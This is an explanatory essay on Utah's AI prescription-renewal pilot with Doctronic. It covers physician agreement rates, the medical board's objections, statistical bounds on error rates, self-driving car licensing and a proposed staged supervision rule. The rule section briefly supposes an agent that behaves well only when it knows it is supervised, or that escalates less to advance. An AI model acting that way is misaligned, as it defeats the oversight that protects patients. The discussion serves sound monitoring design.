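TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months.

| The system's decision | Share of requests | Doctor agreed | Why doctors disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% | They wanted more information, such as laboratory results |
| Pass to a doctor | 28% | 69% | They thought the system was too cautious |

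Together, these figures put overall agreement at about 85%. The press has also reported a figure of 99.2%, but it comes from a different study. Doctronic's proposal, part of the signed agreement, cites the company's own comparison of its system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care visits. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and the leading diagnoses in 81%. Those visits weren't prescription renewals, so 91% is the better guide to how often doctors accept the renewals the system recommends.

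The most important group for safety is the 9% of recommended renewals where the doctor wanted more information, which is about 6.5% of all requests. In Phase Three, most such renewals would go through without a doctor seeing them.

Some of these disagreements may reflect differences between doctors. According to the slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with one another. That is reassuring, but an agreement rate doesn't distinguish cases where two doctors might disagree, such as whether a blood test can wait a month, from cases where the system missed something both would have caught.

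Utah has stricter requirements for some newer pilots of AI systems that diagnose and treat a narrow set of conditions, such as Nolla Health's acne service. These systems must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians and miss no "hard stops", the rules that must block a prescription, before the company can apply to have doctors check prescriptions after they are issued. Doctronic's agreement as signed uses agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gives no number, and 91% would not meet the newer standard.

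The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, states that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the disagreements and rated none of them worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

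### The doctors' objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system had gone live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

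The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This is a good answer for Phase One, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when a patient may receive the drug before any doctor has considered the case.

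The American College of Physicians (ACP) also urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed them to be safe, effective and fair. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argued that renewals are not low-risk paperwork, because a patient's condition may have changed or a laboratory test may be overdue.

In a memorandum of May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared the system with how patients get renewals now. A covering doctor often approves refill requests in a queue after only a limited look at recent tests. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of some drugs without a doctor's approval. Requiring the system always to see a patient's full medical record would therefore hold it to a stricter standard than several existing services. The office admitted that the comparison is imperfect, since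 a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in chronic illness, which the pilot covers.

As a compromise, the office recommended requiring Doctronic to ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, while letting patients decline both. It reasoned that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and the same memorandum proposed requiring up-to-date laboratory results for blood thinners and a blood test for people taking chlorthalidone. This weakens the case for letting patients decline.

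The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that denied any liability for malpractice. It asked Doctronic to exempt renewals from another clause, which capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. These terms might have removed much of the financial pressure that is supposed to keep Doctronic careful.

The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. A medical board working group now meets regularly with the AI office. On October 5, the state announced three more clinical pilots, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One of them, August AI, also renews prescriptions. Its agreement adds outside evaluation, a drug list sorted by risk and clearer rules on liability, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI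 push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

Doctronic's 12 months ended in October 2026. The office says it must decide whether to allow any continuation, and it doesn't appear to have announced that decision or a move to Phase Two.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find no errors. The formula used earlier to detect a substituted model gives an upper bound on the true error rate here too, with 95% confidence instead of 99%. For $n$ independent clean cases, the bound is

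$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 250 clean cases, the bound is about 1.2%. A system that made one error in 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of handling all 250 without an error, so the result is weak evidence against rare errors.

| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

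A single error raises the requirement. With one error, it takes about 47,000 cases to bound the rate at 1 in 10,000.

At 2,000 renewals a month, doctors would need 15 months to check 30,000 cases, even if they checked every renewal. If they checked only 5%, as Phase Three allows, the system would have to issue 600,000 renewals before they had checked 30,000.

A regulator can reach a useful bound on the harm rate with fewer cases if most errors do no harm. Suppose only one wrong renewal in 50 injures anyone. Then 600 cases without an error are enough, because an error rate below 0.5% means a harm rate below 1 in 10,000. But the one-in-50 figure needs evidence, and it will differ between a vitamin and a blood thinner.

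Four assumptions lie behind these figures:

- Future cases resemble the ones that doctors checked. This fails if the first patients are healthier than later ones.
- The cases are independent. If one faulty rule affects every patient with kidney disease, 250 cases that include no such patient reveal nothing about it.
- The system stays the same. After a new model version, clean cases from the old version no longer support the bound. Retesting stored cases can catch old mistakes, but the new version may make different ones.
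- Reviewers notice every error.

The last assumption is probably the weakest. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, 250 cases with no detected errors give an upper bound of 2.4%, not 1.2%. If they trust the system and catch only one error in five, the bound is 6%. Utah's reviewers also judged renewals on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about pregnancy, the reviewer might not know there was an error.

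The state could measure how often reviewing doctors catch the system's errors by planting cases with known errors. If they spot 30 of 40, they catch roughly 75%. The state could also have some doctors interview the patient themselves and decide before they see the system's recommendation.

"Clean" also needs a definition. If every disagreement counted as an error, a system with 91% agreement would make about 22 errors in 250 recommended renewals. The bounds above are useful for Doctronic only if they apply to serious errors, and someone other than Doctronic should decide which errors are serious.

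### Licensing a car to drive itself

Regulators of automated cars have faced the same problem for longer. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculated that such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles.

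American carmakers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection but don't include a driving test for software. No federal agency approves a vehicle before sale, so regulators rely mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls.

Some states also require permits. California has separate ones for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering rides to the public. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented its technology's safety. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Losing a permit can therefore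 badly hurt a company whose business depends on it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be approved before use. The government may authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how each authorized vehicle drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. The government can fine the company or suspend or withdraw the authorization, and giving regulators false safety information is a crime.

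The British system is clearer than Utah's about who faces sanctions. Utah's named prescriber has partial protection from discipline, while the company's duties are split among an agreement, its terms of service and ordinary law. But British authorization has no track record yet. The government planned small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027. American self-driving cars have driven far more on public roads, an advantage that comes partly from being allowed there sooner.

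Authorization doesn't solve the statistical problem either. British officials can't wait for 275 million miles of driving, so they will have to combine road tests with simulations and the company's own safety case.

### Autonomy certificates

A certificate could record how much independence an agent has earned. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang describe five levels according to what the user does:

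1. As operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As consultant, the user gives advice while the agent leads.
4. As approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for something important.
5. As observer, the user can watch and stop the agent but doesn't otherwise take part.

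Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice separate from its ability, so designers can require even a very capable agent to ask before it acts. They propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may work in a particular setting. The developer would submit evidence about the agent's behaviour, and a significant change to the agent or its setting would require a new assessment.

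This would suit Utah's pilot, where the same system might warrant more freedom with allergy tablets than with blood thinners. But a level describes how much the user is involved, not how well the agent works, so the certifier still needs a rule for deciding when an agent qualifies for the next level.

### A rule for promotion and demotion

The following rule is for an agent that renews prescriptions, and it applies separately to each group of drugs. A serious error is a renewal that independent doctors judge could have put the patient in hospital.

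| Stage | What doctors check | Promotion | Demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every renewal, before it is sent | 600 cases with no serious error | None |
| B | Every renewal, within a day | 3,000 further cases with no serious error | To A after one serious error |
| C | A random 10%, plus every complaint | None | To A after one serious error, or to B if doctors reject 18 of the last 200 they checked |

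Promotion also requires that the reviewing doctors have caught at least 90% of planted errors. Otherwise, agents with inattentive reviewers would advance most easily.

An agent that makes a serious error once in 10,000 cases has about a 70% chance of reaching Stage C on its first attempt, compared with about 3% for an agent that makes one in every 1,000 cases. After a serious error, the count starts again only when the company has found and fixed the cause, because a poor agent would eventually pass if it had unlimited attempts.

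The limit of 18 rejections is meant to detect gradual decline. If doctors normally reject 5% of renewals, a batch of 200 has about a 1% chance of reaching the limit. If the rate doubles to 10%, the chance rises to about 70%.

An agent must return to Stage A when its model version changes, while a small repair requires a retest on stored cases. This will annoy companies that update every month, but it gives them a reason to keep a stable version for medical work. The company should also not tell the agent which stage it is in, because the agent could then behave well only in the supervised stages.

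Doctors should also watch how often the agent escalates requests. If it escalates 28% in Stage A but only 15% in Stage C, it is renewing kinds of prescriptions it used to leave to doctors, and its clean record doesn't include them. A drop of that size should send it back to Stage B. Utah already tries to write its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

The state's rules for its diagnosis and treatment pilots come close to automatic demotion. A company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours. As soon as it does, the system's independent work is paused and doctors go back to checking every case.

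### Should the public take part in the test?

A supervised trial still uses real patients to find out whether the agent is safe. After 250 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be 1.2%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 1,000 patients would get a wrong renewal before any doctor looked at it. These patients bear the risk, while the company and future patients get much of the benefit.

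Medicine makes a similar trade-off when it trains doctors. New residents treat real patients because nobody has found another way to produce experienced doctors. A senior doctor, however, can usually step in before a resident does harm. Utah's Phase One also allows intervention before harm, but Phase Two does not.

Supporters reply that running out of medicine also harms patients. In its May memorandum, Utah's AI office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their drugs as prescribed. That figure includes people who stop because of cost or side effects, whom faster renewal wouldn't help. To learn how many people the system helps, the state would need to compare patients who use it with similar patients who renew in the usual way.

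The company can avoid much of the risk by testing the agent before any patient depends on it. It can first test the agent on thousands of past renewals whose outcomes are known, then run a silent trial in which the agent interviews patients but a doctor decides without seeing its recommendation. Neither step exposes anyone to the agent's mistakes, and together they would rule out many unsuitable agents.

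The remaining risk is easier to justify when a mistake is reversible. A patient who gets one unnecessary month of allergy tablets will probably be fine, but one who keeps taking a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer may not be. The early stages should therefore begin with low-risk drugs, as August AI's pilot does, and a serious error should stop the trial for that group at once. Under the rule above, doctors would usually find the first serious error in Stage B within a day, before many more patients encountered the same fault.

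Patients should also be able to refuse. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to tell patients they are dealing with AI and to let them ask for a doctor. The company could also tell them that doctors wanted more information in 9% of the renewals the system recommended. Someone taking a blood thinner might then prefer to wait for an appointment.
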